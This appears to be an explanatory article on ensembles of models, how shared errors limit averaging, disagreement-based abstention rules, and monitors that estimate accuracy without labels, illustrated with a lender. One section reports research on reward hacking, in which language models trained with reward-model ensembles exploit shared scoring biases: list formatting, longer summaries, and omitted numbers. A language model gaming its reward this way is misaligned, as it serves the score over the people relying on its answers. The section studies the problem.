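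Those correlations aren't especially low. Five members with correlations in that range have an equivalent number between 1.4 and 2.0. A better reason for hope is that models that get a calculation wrong can give different wrong answers. In one question, five models had to calculate the value of $50,000 after 18 months at 5% interest, compounded weekly. Two gave the correct $53,892.27 and the other three each gave a different wrong amount, so the most common answer was correct even though most of the models were wrong.

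Arithmetic slips and rounding problems made up 68% of all errors. These seem more likely to lead models to different wrong answers than a shared misunderstanding of the law would. It is unclear how often they did, because the correlations are based only on whether each answer was right. Most of the researchers work for Omni Calculator, whose tools supplied the reference answers. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the digits the calculator displayed.

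### Averages of numerical estimates

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured shared error in numerical answers to Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate, such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. They collected about 2.5 million answers to 529 questions from fifteen language models and measured each error in powers of ten.

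Averaging 30 answers from the same model to the same question reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had been independent and unbiased on each question, the error would have fallen by 74–79%. The errors of two such answers had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 answers were equivalent to only 1.1 independent ones.

Different models also made similar errors. The correlation between two models' mean errors on each question was 0.64–0.67 once a few extreme questions no longer dominated the calculation. At 0.64, the 15 models are equivalent to 1.5 independent members, as in the earlier example.

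In the main experiment, all 15 models also overestimated on average, so combining them left the average bias unchanged. If their biases had been independent, combining them would have reduced it by a factor of about 3.87, the square root of 15.

Mixing models still helped a little. A mixture of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% lower error than teams made from each model alone. But none of the 4,928 mixtures tested was significantly better than a team made only from the most accurate model.

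Fortuna and Bertalanič also found that the spread of answers could change greatly while the error barely changed. When copies of a model were given each other's answers and revised their own, the spread fell by 93% but the error they shared stayed the same. Increasing the randomness of each model's answers more than quadrupled the spread but changed the team's error by only about 1%. A lender that gives the models in its ensemble each other's predictions could therefore produce agreement without making the predictions more reliable.

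Fortuna and Bertalanič used the known answers to nine-tenths of the questions to fit a correction, then applied it to the rest. This removed the models' average overestimate but not their errors on particular questions. The models had at most 72 billion parameters and answered with their extended reasoning modes switched off, so the figures may not apply to the largest current systems.

Disease forecasts show a similar pattern. In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, Dudley and Eisenberg (2026) analysed weekly COVID-19 case forecasts that research groups submitted to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The average correlation between two models' errors was about 0.60. Many of the models belonged to a few families, and when Dudley and Eisenberg sorted them into four clusters, the average correlation within clusters was 0.91. Most models relied on the same counts of cases, hospital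 admissions and deaths.

Dudley and Eisenberg cite an evaluation of the accuracy of 28 models that forecast deaths. It divided each model's error by that of a simple forecast that repeats the latest observation. The median model scored 0.87, the best 0.67 and the ensemble 0.66, so the ensemble was much more accurate than a typical member but barely more accurate than the best one.

The variance formula gives a similar result. With r = 0.60, averaging 28 equally accurate, unbiased models should leave 78% of the typical error, lowering the median model's 0.87 to 0.68. The match is only suggestive, because the correlation comes from case forecasts and the accuracy figures come from death forecasts. Dudley and Eisenberg's estimate of what independent models could achieve is too optimistic, because it divides the typical error by 28 instead of by the square root of 28, about 5.3.

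One recommendation is to publish each model's contribution to the ensemble alongside its own accuracy. Another is to recalculate error correlations over a moving window, because models that fail separately in one period may fail together in the next.

### Choosing members that fail differently

If members' errors were independent, the best five-member ensemble would consist of the five most accurate models. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves this for questions with two possible answers and examines what changes when errors are correlated.

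They describe joint errors with a Gaussian copula, a way to represent how variables move together separately from how each behaves alone. Model j has a hidden score on each question:

Zⱼ = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × ξⱼ

U is the same for all models and represents how easy the question is, while ξⱼ is specific to model j. Both are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Model j is wrong when its hidden score Zⱼ falls below a threshold that matches its overall error rate. ρ is the correlation between the models' hidden scores, so it isn't interchangeable with r.

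Even with unlimited members of equal accuracy α and the best possible rule for combining their answers, the error rate can't fall below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) ÷ √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For models that are right 75% of the time, with ρ = 0.55, this minimum is about 18%. Unlimited members would therefore reduce the error rate only from 25% to 18%. The value of 0.55 is the average that Turkmen and colleagues measured among 12 language models on yes-or-no medical questions. The fitted copula also closely reproduced how often several of these models failed at once.

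They choose members with a different calculation, which directly uses the models' past answers. It starts with the most informative model, then repeatedly adds the one whose answers provide the most information about the correct answer beyond what the models already chosen provide. In one run on the medical questions, this selected two models from OpenAI and one each from three other developers. Choosing by accuracy alone selected four OpenAI models in a row.

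The gain was small. With five members, the error rate averaged 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. Choosing members mainly for being different did worse, at around 17.3%, because it added weak models early.

The method also needs many labelled cases. Five members can produce 32 patterns of yes-or-no answers, but 12 can produce 4,096, many of which rarely or never appear in the data. Turkmen and colleagues found that performance got worse when they used all 12 models. They also chose and tested members on random splits of the same questions, so the advantage might not hold under a shift. A lender could apply the same calculation to loans from several regions or years, then test the chosen members on a period it had left out.

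### Training that seeks out shared errors

In the cases so far, the inputs changed for reasons unrelated to the members' errors. The problem is worse when something searches for inputs that the members overrate, as can happen when developers train a language model with a reward model.

A reward model scores a language model's answers. Developers usually train the reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. They then use reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to write the kinds of answer that score highly. If the reward model overrates long answers, the language model's answers tend to get longer, which researchers call reward hacking.

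Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether an ensemble of reward models prevents reward hacking in *Helping or Herding?* They trained five copies of the text model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, the largest with 3 billion parameters. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of training text each copy saw.

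For each task, they then fine-tuned every copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size. They built two kinds of five-member ensemble from these. Members of a fine-tuning ensemble came from the same pretrained copy, while members of a pretraining ensemble came from different copies.

The reward models had nearly the same accuracy on familiar data. But when choosing the best of 16 sampled answers, two reward models from different pretrained copies picked different answers more than half the time, on both summaries and helpful dialogue.

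Ensembles made better choices than single models. When Eisenstein and colleagues used the largest reward models to pick the best of several summaries of Reddit posts, the chosen summary beat one from the original language model in 85.3% of cases with a single reward model, 87.3% with a fine-tuning ensemble and 90% with a pretraining ensemble. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same data, so it might share the members' errors. A separate language model that had not seen those data also rated the ensembles' results higher, but its ratings showed more reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

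The ensembles didn't stop several kinds of hacking, because their members all rewarded the same features:

- On helpful dialogue, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, from about 8% in the human preference data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post.
- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which left fewer claims to get wrong.

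Eisenstein and colleagues also tried lowering the ensemble's score when its members disagreed. This made little difference overall, and it can't remove an exploit that all the members score highly. As training went on, the reward models disagreed more about how to rank answers, but they all still rewarded the exploited features.

An invented example shows why selecting high scores is harsher than ordinary shift. Suppose the true quality of candidate answers and each reward model's error both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and the error is independent of the quality. The errors average zero, so a reward model doesn't overestimate a randomly chosen answer on average. The table shows what happens when the highest-scoring of 16 answers is selected.

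| Scorer | Average overestimate of the winner | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Five, with error correlation 0.64 | 0.96 | 1.35 |
| Five, with independent errors | 0.32 | 1.61 |

The highest-scoring answer tends to be both good and overrated. Averaging five correlated reward models removes most of their individual errors, so about nine-tenths of the remaining overestimate comes from errors they share. Increasing the number of candidates from 16 to 1,000 raises the overestimate from 0.96 to 1.76. A new scanner or town might bring cases that the members overrate or underrate, but selecting for high scores always favours the overrated ones.

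In this calculation, more searching still improves true quality. Reinforcement learning can do worse, because it changes the language model repeatedly and can move its answers far from anything in the reward models' training data. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction on such answers. In some runs, the larger reward model's scores fell even as the training objective kept improving. This happened most clearly with single reward models. With pretraining ensembles, it happened only when the members were the smallest size.

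Developers can also penalise the language model for moving far from its original behaviour. This limits the damage but doesn't correct the reward models' errors, and it holds back real improvements.

The evidence on how well ensembles work against reward hacking is mixed. Coste and colleagues (2023) argued that ensembles are an effective remedy, based on model-generated preference labels. Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and reached a less favourable conclusion. They also point out that later work on more efficient reward-model ensembles varied only the fine-tuning, which produced the less diverse kind of ensemble in their own tests.

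The lender could face a milder version of this problem if brokers learn which kinds of applications it approves. Suppose all five of its models underestimate the risk of applicants who report income from a second job. A broker who notices that such applications succeed will send more of them, and perhaps encourage applicants to exaggerate second jobs. All five models will still rate these applicants as safe. The lender could detect the problem by comparing predicted and actual default rates for each broker, once enough of the loans have been repaid or defaulted.

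## Using disagreement to flag individual predictions

The lender can measure disagreement as soon as an application arrives. If the ensemble members differ too much about an applicant, the lender can abstain, which means not acting on the prediction and using a fallback, such as a human underwriter. This requires a disagreement score for each prediction and a threshold above which the lender abstains.

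### Scores for a single prediction

Engineers commonly compute one of four scores from the members' probabilities:

- The top probability is the averaged probability of the outcome that the ensemble considers most likely.
- The entropy of the average measures how evenly the averaged probabilities spread over the possible outcomes.
- The vote split counts how many members favour each outcome.
- Mutual information is the entropy of the average minus the average of the members' own entropies.

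The entropy of a prediction, in bits, is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible outcomes. It is 0 when one outcome is certain and 1 when two outcomes are equally likely. The table gives the scores for three invented applicants and two ensemble members.

| Members' probabilities of default | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.99 and 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability of the average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
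| Vote split | 1 to 1 | No preference | 2 to 0 |
| Entropy of the average (bits) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Average entropy (bits) | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |

The top probability and entropy of the average prediction are the same for the applicant with member predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 as for the applicant with 0.5 and 0.5. Mutual information is higher for the first applicant because the members' predictions differ. Each of those predictions is fairly confident, and more evidence about such applicants might resolve the disagreement. For the second applicant, every member predicts even odds. Researchers therefore often use mutual information to estimate epistemic uncertainty and the average of the members' entropies to estimate aleatoric uncertainty.

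Suppose the applicant at 0.99 repays. Both members were almost certain and wrong, yet every score ranked this prediction as the safest of the three. A score that uses only the members' predictions cannot detect a mistake they all share. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which tests networks that stand in for engineering simulations, warns of the same problem when members are highly correlated.

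The vote split works poorly for the lender because nearly all its predictions are below 50%. If five members put an applicant's risk at 1%, 1%, 2%, 6% and 40%, they all vote for repayment, so the vote split shows no disagreement. The mutual information is 0.15 bits, whereas it would be zero if all five had predicted the average of 10%.

Another common measure is the variance of the members' probabilities, which is 0.16 for members at 0.9 and 0.1. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) uses the fact that this variance equals the members' average Brier score minus the ensemble's. Whether the applicant repays or defaults, these two members average 0.41 and the ensemble scores 0.25. Two members that both predict 0.5 also give an ensemble score of 0.25, but their variance is zero. The variance therefore measures exactly how much averaging improved on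 the members' average score, but not how good the averaged prediction is.

### Disagreement and the training procedure

Mutual information estimates ignorance well only if the members' differences reflect what the data leave undetermined. Young tested this with a noisier version of the hidden-switch example, in which outcomes in region 1 match the switch 90% of the time. A forecaster who knew the switch would predict 0.9 or 0.1. Members that accurately represented ignorance of the switch would split between those two values and have a mutual information of 0.53 bits.

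Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on this problem. Their mutual information fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end, although the true value stayed at 0.53. A network without information about the switch minimizes its expected log loss by predicting 0.5, so all eight converged on 0.5 when they should have disagreed.

That result applies to networks that learn from many versions of a problem, with the switch set differently each time, but the lender trains its networks on one set of loans. The closest case that Young analyses is a linear model with more weights than training examples. In that model, doubling the typical size of the random starting weights quadruples the variance between members' predictions on an unfamiliar input, even with the same training data. The same disagreement score can therefore mean different things in different ensembles, so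 the lender can't borrow a threshold from someone else's.

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) is more favourable to ensembles, because in its experiments the randomness of training appeared to account for most of the epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble whose members differ only in their random seeds misses the rest, which comes from the particular sample of borrowers drawn.

### Turning a score into a rule

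A rule for abstaining has a coverage, which is the share of predictions that the lender accepts, and a selective risk, which is the share of accepted predictions that are wrong. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is informative, also lowers selective risk. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives a risk-coverage curve.

In an invented example, the lender's ensemble again classifies loans into four categories, from repaid on time to defaulted. The lender takes ten held-out loans with known outcomes and ranks them from lowest to highest mutual information.

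| Mutual information (bits) | Prediction | Coverage if the lender stops here | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.02 | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.03 | Right | 30% | 0% |
| 0.05 | Wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 0.08 | Right | 50% | 20% |
| 0.12 | Right | 60% | 17% |
| 0.20 | Right | 70% | 14% |
| 0.31 | Wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 0.40 | Right | 90% | 22% |
| 0.55 | Wrong | 100% | 30% |

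If the lender tolerates a selective risk of 15%, it can set the threshold at 0.20 bits and accept seven of the ten predictions. If it tolerates only 10%, it has to lower the threshold to 0.03 bits and reject seven, four of which were right. A higher threshold would let in the loan at 0.05 bits, where the members nearly agreed on the wrong category.

The ten selective risks average 15.3%, which approximates the area under the curve, a measure researchers use to compare scores. A perfect score would have ranked the three mistakes last and averaged 6.5%, while a random order would average 30%.

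Ten loans are far too few for choosing a threshold. With one mistake among the seven accepted predictions, a 95% upper bound on the true selective risk is about 52%. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, give the minimum number of independent cases needed to show that an error rate is below a limit α, with a chance δ of being mistaken:

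n ≥ ln δ ÷ ln(1 − α)

With a δ of 5%, the lender needs at least 59 accepted predictions with no mistakes for a limit of 5%, and at least 299 for a limit of 1%. If any of those predictions is wrong, it needs more.

Trying many thresholds on the same loans may turn up one that meets the limit only by luck. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a method for decision systems built on language models, avoids this by proposing thresholds on one half of the held-out data and testing them on the other, from the strictest to the most permissive. A threshold passes if a 90% upper bound on its selective risk is below the limit. Testing stops at the first failure, and the system uses the last threshold that passed. If none passed, it abstains on everything. *SIFT* (2026), a method for checking language models' reasoning, also uses an upper bound. Among the thresholds that meet the limit, it chooses the one that accepts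 the most cases.

The chosen threshold will still vary from one sample of held-out loans to another. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) recommends measuring this variation by resampling the held-out data many times and choosing a threshold on each resample. If the thresholds range from 0.05 to 0.40 bits, the lender needs more loans before relying on any of them. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) suggests averaging thresholds over several folds, but it lists distribution shift as a separate source of error. Adding held-out loans from good years makes the threshold more precise only for good years.

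### Why the threshold drifts after a shift

Suppose the lender's threshold accepts 80% of right predictions and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 predictions in a normal month, 100 are wrong. The lender accepts 720 right predictions and 30 wrong ones, a selective risk of 4%. If a shift doubles the number of wrong predictions to 200 and the threshold still accepts the same shares, the lender accepts 640 right predictions and 60 wrong ones. The selective risk rises to 8.6%, but the score still ranks right and wrong predictions as well as before, so its AUROC doesn't change.

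Patel and Jung measured this kind of drift in ensembles of four networks that detect cars in LiDAR (laser) scans. They scored each detection and chose score thresholds so that, averaged over scans, at most 10% of accepted detections would be wrong. They then used the same thresholds at a greater distance, in rain, and on a second dataset with its own separately trained detector. The score was based on the members' average confidence in the rain test, and in the other two tests on how much the members disagreed about a car's position and size.

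| Change | Wrong detections before any filtering | AUROC of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far | 34% to 76% | 0.915 to 0.845 |
| Clear weather to rain | 33% to 42% | 0.844 to 0.856 |
| One dataset and detector to another | 35% to 55% | 0.749 to 0.905 |

In rain, the share of accepted detections that were wrong rose from 9% to 17%, although the AUROC also rose slightly. Part of the increase came from the larger number of wrong detections, and the rest from how they were spread over the scans, since a mistake counts for more in a scan with few accepted detections. The rainy scenes also differed from the clear ones in location and traffic, so rain may not have been the only cause.

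The disagreement score separated correct from wrong detections less well as distance increased. It separated them better on the second dataset than on the one Patel and Jung used to choose the threshold, but its values shifted. The median for correct detections fell from 0.23 to 0.12, and the threshold that had accepted 8% of wrong detections on the first dataset accepted about 25% on the second.

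When Patel and Jung set a stricter limit of at most 1% wrong, the thresholds that still met it after a change accepted at most 29% of the correct detections. The size of the drift is also uncertain, because successive scans from one drive are nearly identical. When they counted each recording as a single case, only 5 of their 240 tests were conclusive. Loans have a similar problem. All the loans from one month share the same economy, so a thousand of them provide little evidence about how the threshold will perform in another month.

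### The dispute over diversity

Training doesn't make ensemble members agree on unfamiliar inputs, so researchers expected disagreement to rise on those inputs and to serve as a warning unavailable from any single model. Two studies from 2022 challenged this expectation.

Abe and colleagues tested ensembles of five networks on photographs. As expected, the networks disagreed more on shifted photographs, but individual networks were also less certain about them. When the networks' average uncertainty was equal, disagreement was nearly the same on familiar and shifted photographs. Disagreement therefore added little information about the shift beyond what average uncertainty already provided.

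They also compared an ensemble of four networks with one larger network. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on familiar photographs and 0.210 on a newly collected set. Both also improved on a single small network for mostly the same photographs, and their gains had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar data and 0.76 on the new set. More generally, an ensemble did about as well on shifted photographs as a single model with the same performance on familiar ones.

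Abe and colleagues regard ensembles as a reliable way to improve a network, and note that training one large network to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward. An ensemble can have a considerable advantage over a single network of the same size. Under the strongest distortions in Zamyatin and colleagues' test, a deep ensemble was only slightly more accurate than a single network (57.5% against 55.8%), but its log loss was much lower (1.7 against 2.5).

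Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, asked which score best detects images that belong to none of a model's categories. They trained five networks on 200 categories of photographs, then tested them on nine collections of unfamiliar images, including medical images, textures and wildlife photographs from iNaturalist.

| Score | Average AUROC, nine collections | AUROC, wildlife |
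|---|---|---|
| Entropy of a single network | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Entropy of the ensemble's average | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Average entropy of the members | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Mutual information | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Average energy of the members | 0.90 | 0.92 |

Mutual information did worse than a single network's entropy. Xia and Bouganis explain that ensemble members can disagree strongly only if each is confident. On most unfamiliar images, each member was already unsure, so they could not disagree much. Mutual information did best only on a collection of images selected because a network was confident about them.

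Ensembles still improved detection, but for a different reason. Each member fails to recognise some images as unfamiliar, and these images differ between members, so averaging their separate scores cancels some of the mistakes. Averaging also helps with scores that don't measure disagreement. The best one, energy, uses the size of a network's raw outputs before it converts them into probabilities.

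An earlier study, *Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020), used data more like the lender's to predict deaths in intensive care from 588 numerical features of patients' records. The researchers left groups of patients out of training, such as those with epilepsy or those admitted for planned treatment, and checked whether various uncertainty scores would flag them. Neither ensembles nor single networks did so reliably, and the only group they flagged was newborns, whose records differed most from the rest.

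Ulmer and colleagues also multiplied one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. Most models became more confident as the values became more extreme, and their AUROC for spotting the altered records fell well below 0.5. This is expected from the theorem on ReLU networks. If every ensemble member approaches certainty about the same outcome, disagreement disappears too. One kind of ensemble avoided the problem by pulling each member towards its own random set of weights during training, but it predicted deaths slightly less well.

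A model may still predict correctly for an unfamiliar patient, so failing to flag one is not always harmful. The result on corrupted records is more worrying for the lender, because a misplaced decimal point in an applicant's income could produce a confident prediction on which all five ensemble members agree.

### Later evidence from brain scans and El Niño

Two more recent studies found distribution shifts that affected the disagreement between ensemble members but not the members' own uncertainty. In *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026) trained three networks with different seeds to outline brain tumours in MRI scans. They then degraded the scans of 271 held-out patients by adding noise, blurring them, changing their contrast and making their brightness uneven, as a faulty or unfamiliar scanner might.

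Severely uneven brightness lowered a single network's overlap with the correct outlines from 0.900 to 0.882, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The network's calibration error rose by about 25%, but its average uncertainty rose by only about 5%. Disagreement among the three networks rose by 23% under uneven brightness and by 31% under severe blur.

Part of this contrast arises because Shet and colleagues measured disagreement as a variance, which squares differences. A 5% increase in the members' differences would therefore appear as about a 10% increase in disagreement. The reported increases are still well above that, but they are averages over all patients, relative to clean versions of the same scans. A hospital with a new scanner has no clean versions to compare against, and the study doesn't show how many individual scans a disagreement threshold would have caught. Within a scan, uncertainty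 became slightly worse at locating errors, with the AUROC falling from about 0.87 to 0.86. Disagreement was more useful for detecting that something was wrong with the scans than for finding which parts of an outline to correct.

In *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, McAfee and Barnes (2025) studied forecasts of El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific, and La Niña, its cool counterpart. They used simulations from a climate model covering 1850 to 2100. Each ensemble had 100 networks, which predicted the state of the Pacific up to 24 months ahead from three months of sea temperatures, ocean heat and winds. One ensemble trained on the years up to 1949, another on the years up to 2024, and a third on nearly the whole period, including the warmer future.

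From about 2040, errors and disagreement rose together, and they rose much more in the two ensembles that hadn't been trained on the future climate. But for forecasts more than about ten months ahead, the members' average entropy fell slightly. The individual networks became more confident as they became less accurate, so a forecaster who relied only on that entropy would have concluded that the Pacific was getting easier to predict.

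Disagreement did not predict the size of the errors well. It rose most for forecasts a few months ahead, while errors grew relatively more at five to ten months. Accuracy fell most for forecasts that started from La Niña conditions, yet disagreement rose about equally from all starting conditions. McAfee and Barnes point out that disagreement can't detect a shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

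These studies don't overturn the 2022 results. Neither compared its ensemble with a larger single network, and neither matched familiar and shifted inputs on the members' average uncertainty, as Abe and colleagues did. The El Niño result may even fit Xia and Bouganis's explanation. McAfee and Barnes found that at long range, where the members were least certain, lower uncertainty went with higher disagreement. Members that became more confident could disagree more.

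Which score is more useful therefore seems to depend on how a shift changes the members' own confidence. If they become less confident, as they did on most unfamiliar photographs, their average entropy already provides a warning and disagreement adds little. If their confidence stays the same or rises, disagreement may be the only warning. Loan default is a noisy outcome, like El Niño two years ahead, so the lender has reason to record both scores. The intensive-care results are a reason to test both scores on groups of borrowers left out of training before relying on either.

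### What a score lets the lender infer

A high disagreement score is a reason to doubt a prediction but not to assume it is wrong. In the example with 1,000 predictions, the lender flagged 250 in the normal month, and 180 of those were right. A score twice as high also doesn't mean an error twice as large. From a high score, the lender can infer that several networks fitted the same loans but reached different conclusions about the applicant, so the training data didn't determine the answer. That justifies an underwriter's review. It may also justify collecting outcomes for similar applicants, which would be pointless if all the networks had agreed on a probability near 50%.

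A low score suggests only that retraining the same kind of network on the same loans would probably give a similar prediction. The prediction may be correct, or the members may share a mistake. In the normal month, 4% of accepted predictions were wrong, but the lender can apply that figure to a new applicant only with separate evidence that conditions resemble that month's. In the recession, the members agree as closely as before, so the rule accepts every loan it would have accepted in a good year.

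## Looking for model failure before outcomes are known

The lender needs evidence that conditions still resemble those in which it chose its threshold. It makes 1,000 loans a month, so it can look for that evidence across each month's batch, six months before the outcomes arrive. An input-only monitor computes an alarm from a batch's inputs and the models' outputs alone. Some of these monitors estimate how accurate a model is on the new batch, and others only test whether its accuracy has fallen.

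### Estimates from confidence

The simplest way to estimate a model's accuracy on a new batch is to average its confidence over that batch. The two match if the model is calibrated on that batch. But distribution shift tends to make models overconfident, so the estimate is often too high when the lender most needs an accurate one.

Two corrections use held-out cases with known outcomes. In this invented example, the lender's model again sorts loans into four categories.

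| | Held-out loans | New batch |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | Unknown |
| Average confidence | 88% | 81% |
| Predictions with confidence above 0.75 | 80% | 68% |

Using average confidence as the estimate of accuracy on the new batch gives 81%, but on the held-out loans the model's average confidence was eight percentage points higher than its accuracy. The difference of confidences method instead subtracts the seven-point fall in average confidence from the held-out accuracy of 80%, which gives an estimate of 73%.

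Average thresholded confidence, a method from Garg and colleagues, sets a confidence threshold so that the share of held-out predictions above it equals the share that were correct. In this example, 80% of held-out predictions were correct and 80% had confidence above 0.75, so the threshold is 0.75. In the new batch, 68% of predictions exceed the threshold, so the estimated accuracy is 68%. The probabilities don't have to be calibrated, but the share of predictions above the threshold must still match the share that are correct in the new batch.

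These methods can rank batches by accuracy well and still give estimates far from the true accuracy. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, tested all three on CIFAR-10 photographs with 19 kinds of distortion at five strengths. They separated high-accuracy batches from low-accuracy ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.998). But the estimates from average confidence were off by 23 percentage points on average and those from difference of confidences by 18, compared with 6 for average thresholded confidence.

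### Estimates from agreement

A lender can also estimate accuracy from how often models agree. Suppose for each loan in some group, 80% of networks trained with different seeds would predict repayment and 20% would predict default. Two networks chosen at random then disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the loans. If borrowers repay 80% of these loans, a randomly chosen network is wrong on 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of them. The disagreement rate then equals the error rate, and the lender can measure disagreement before outcomes are known.

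The match between disagreement and error rate depends on the networks' votes splitting in the same proportions as the outcomes. If the share of loans repaid falls to 60% while the networks predict as before, the error rate rises to 44% but disagreement stays at 32%.

A related method uses many models. When researchers plot how often pairs of models agree on new data against how often they agree on old data, the points often fall along a line. Plotting the models' accuracies in the same way often gives nearly the same line. An analyst can therefore fit a line to the agreement rates and use it to estimate a model's accuracy on new data from its known accuracy on old data.

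*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten estimators, including this one, average thresholded confidence and difference of confidences, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. Most estimators ranked performance well on synthetic distortions but generally failed on natural shifts, such as new camera locations, backgrounds or groups of people.

Earlier studies relied mostly on the synthetic distortions, so they probably made the estimators look more dependable than they are. Sanderink's test may have the same problem. Nearly all of the 29 datasets contain images and none contains loans, so the lender can't learn from the benchmark which estimator would suit its own data. Yu and colleagues also left out methods that require training additional models.

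### Critics that look for disagreement

*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) reports that accuracy estimates based on confidence and agreement are often too high under large shifts. A more cautious approach is to look for an upper limit on the error rate by training a critic, a second model that agrees with the deployed model on old inputs but disagrees with it as much as possible on new ones. If such a critic exists, the old data cannot rule out errors in the deployed model's predictions on the new inputs.

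Rosenfeld and Garg introduced a measure of this in 2023:

disagreement discrepancy = disagreement rate on new inputs − disagreement rate on old inputs

It leads to an upper limit on the error rate in two steps. First, imagine a perfect model that always predicts the true outcome. The deployed model's error rate is its rate of disagreement with the perfect model, so

error on new inputs = error on old inputs + discrepancy with the perfect model

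Nobody has the perfect model, but substituting the critic for it gives an upper bound on the true error if the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as the perfect model's.

Suppose the deployed model is wrong on 10% of old inputs, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of old inputs and 20% of new ones. The limit is 10% + (20% − 3%) = 27%, before allowing for sampling error. At 95% confidence, that allowance is about 3 percentage points with 10,000 inputs in each batch, which raises the limit to 30%. With 1,000 inputs in each batch, the allowance is about 9 points and the limit is 36%.

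The argument assumes that a single model can fit both the old and new data perfectly, which rules out concept shift. Mishra and Liu give a more general version with an extra term for the lowest combined error any single model could achieve on both. Calculating this term requires outcomes from the new data, so in practice they follow Rosenfeld and Garg and set it to zero.

Mishra and Liu address a problem that arises when new inputs resemble old ones. Training pushes the critic to agree with the deployed model on the old inputs and disagree with it on the new ones, even where the two are similar. This makes training unstable and can produce critics that disagree more than necessary. Their overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy (ODD) adds a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. Each new input then counts towards the critic's disagreement in proportion to how confidently the classifier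 identifies it as new. They report that the resulting limits are tighter than the original ones on several real datasets and still reliable.

Tighter limits are safe only if, as ODD assumes, the deployed model is no less accurate on new data than on old in the region of overlap. Some limits may also already be too low. The usual training methods need a smooth objective, and a count of the critic's disagreements is not smooth, so researchers train the critic on a substitute. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that a critic can optimise the existing substitutes perfectly without reaching the largest possible discrepancy. Their own substitute produced a larger discrepancy in almost 80% of the cases they tested. If a critic falls short of the perfect model's discrepancy, the true error may exceed the limit.

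### Detectron and D3M

Detectron (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2023) uses critics for a simpler purpose, to test whether a shift is harmful. It trains critics to disagree with the deployed model on a new batch while still predicting the old outcomes correctly, and raises an alarm if they disagree unusually often. Under the weights given by Marchant and colleagues, disagreeing on the entire new batch counts about as much as avoiding a single mistake on the training data, so the objective gives little reward for sacrificing accuracy on old cases.

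Detectron needs the original training data and new training for every batch. That is awkward for a hospital or a lender with private records. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, avoid both requirements with a method called D3M, short for Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring. Krishnan worked on this method too. It replaces the trained critics with random variations on the deployed model:

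1. Train the model with a Bayesian last layer, which gives a normal distribution for each class's score instead of a single number. The model predicts the class with the highest average probability over random draws from these distributions.
2. Draw a sample of familiar inputs that were not in the training set. Their outcomes aren't needed.
3. Generate many alternative sets of predictions for the sample. For each set, draw new scores, turn them into probabilities, and pick a class for each input at random according to those probabilities.
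4. Work out how often each set differs from the model's own predictions, and record the highest rate.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times to see how high this maximum usually gets on familiar inputs.
6. Once the model is in use, calculate the same maximum for each new batch of the same size. Raise an alarm if it reaches a level that only a chosen share of the familiar samples reached, such as the top 10%.

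Only the last layer varies, so the alternative sets of predictions would otherwise nearly all match the model's own. D3M makes them differ more by picking classes at random and using a temperature setting that flattens the probabilities. If the temperature is too high, D3M raises an alarm for every batch, even familiar ones.

If 10% of familiar batches trigger an alarm, a lender that checks once a month has a 72% chance of at least one false alarm in an ordinary year.

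The theory behind D3M covers an idealised version of the method for two-class problems, which searches every model that is accurate on old data. The theory assumes that the relation between inputs and outcomes hasn't changed. Under that assumption, if the deployed model's error rises, the perfect model, which is among those searched, must disagree with it more than before.

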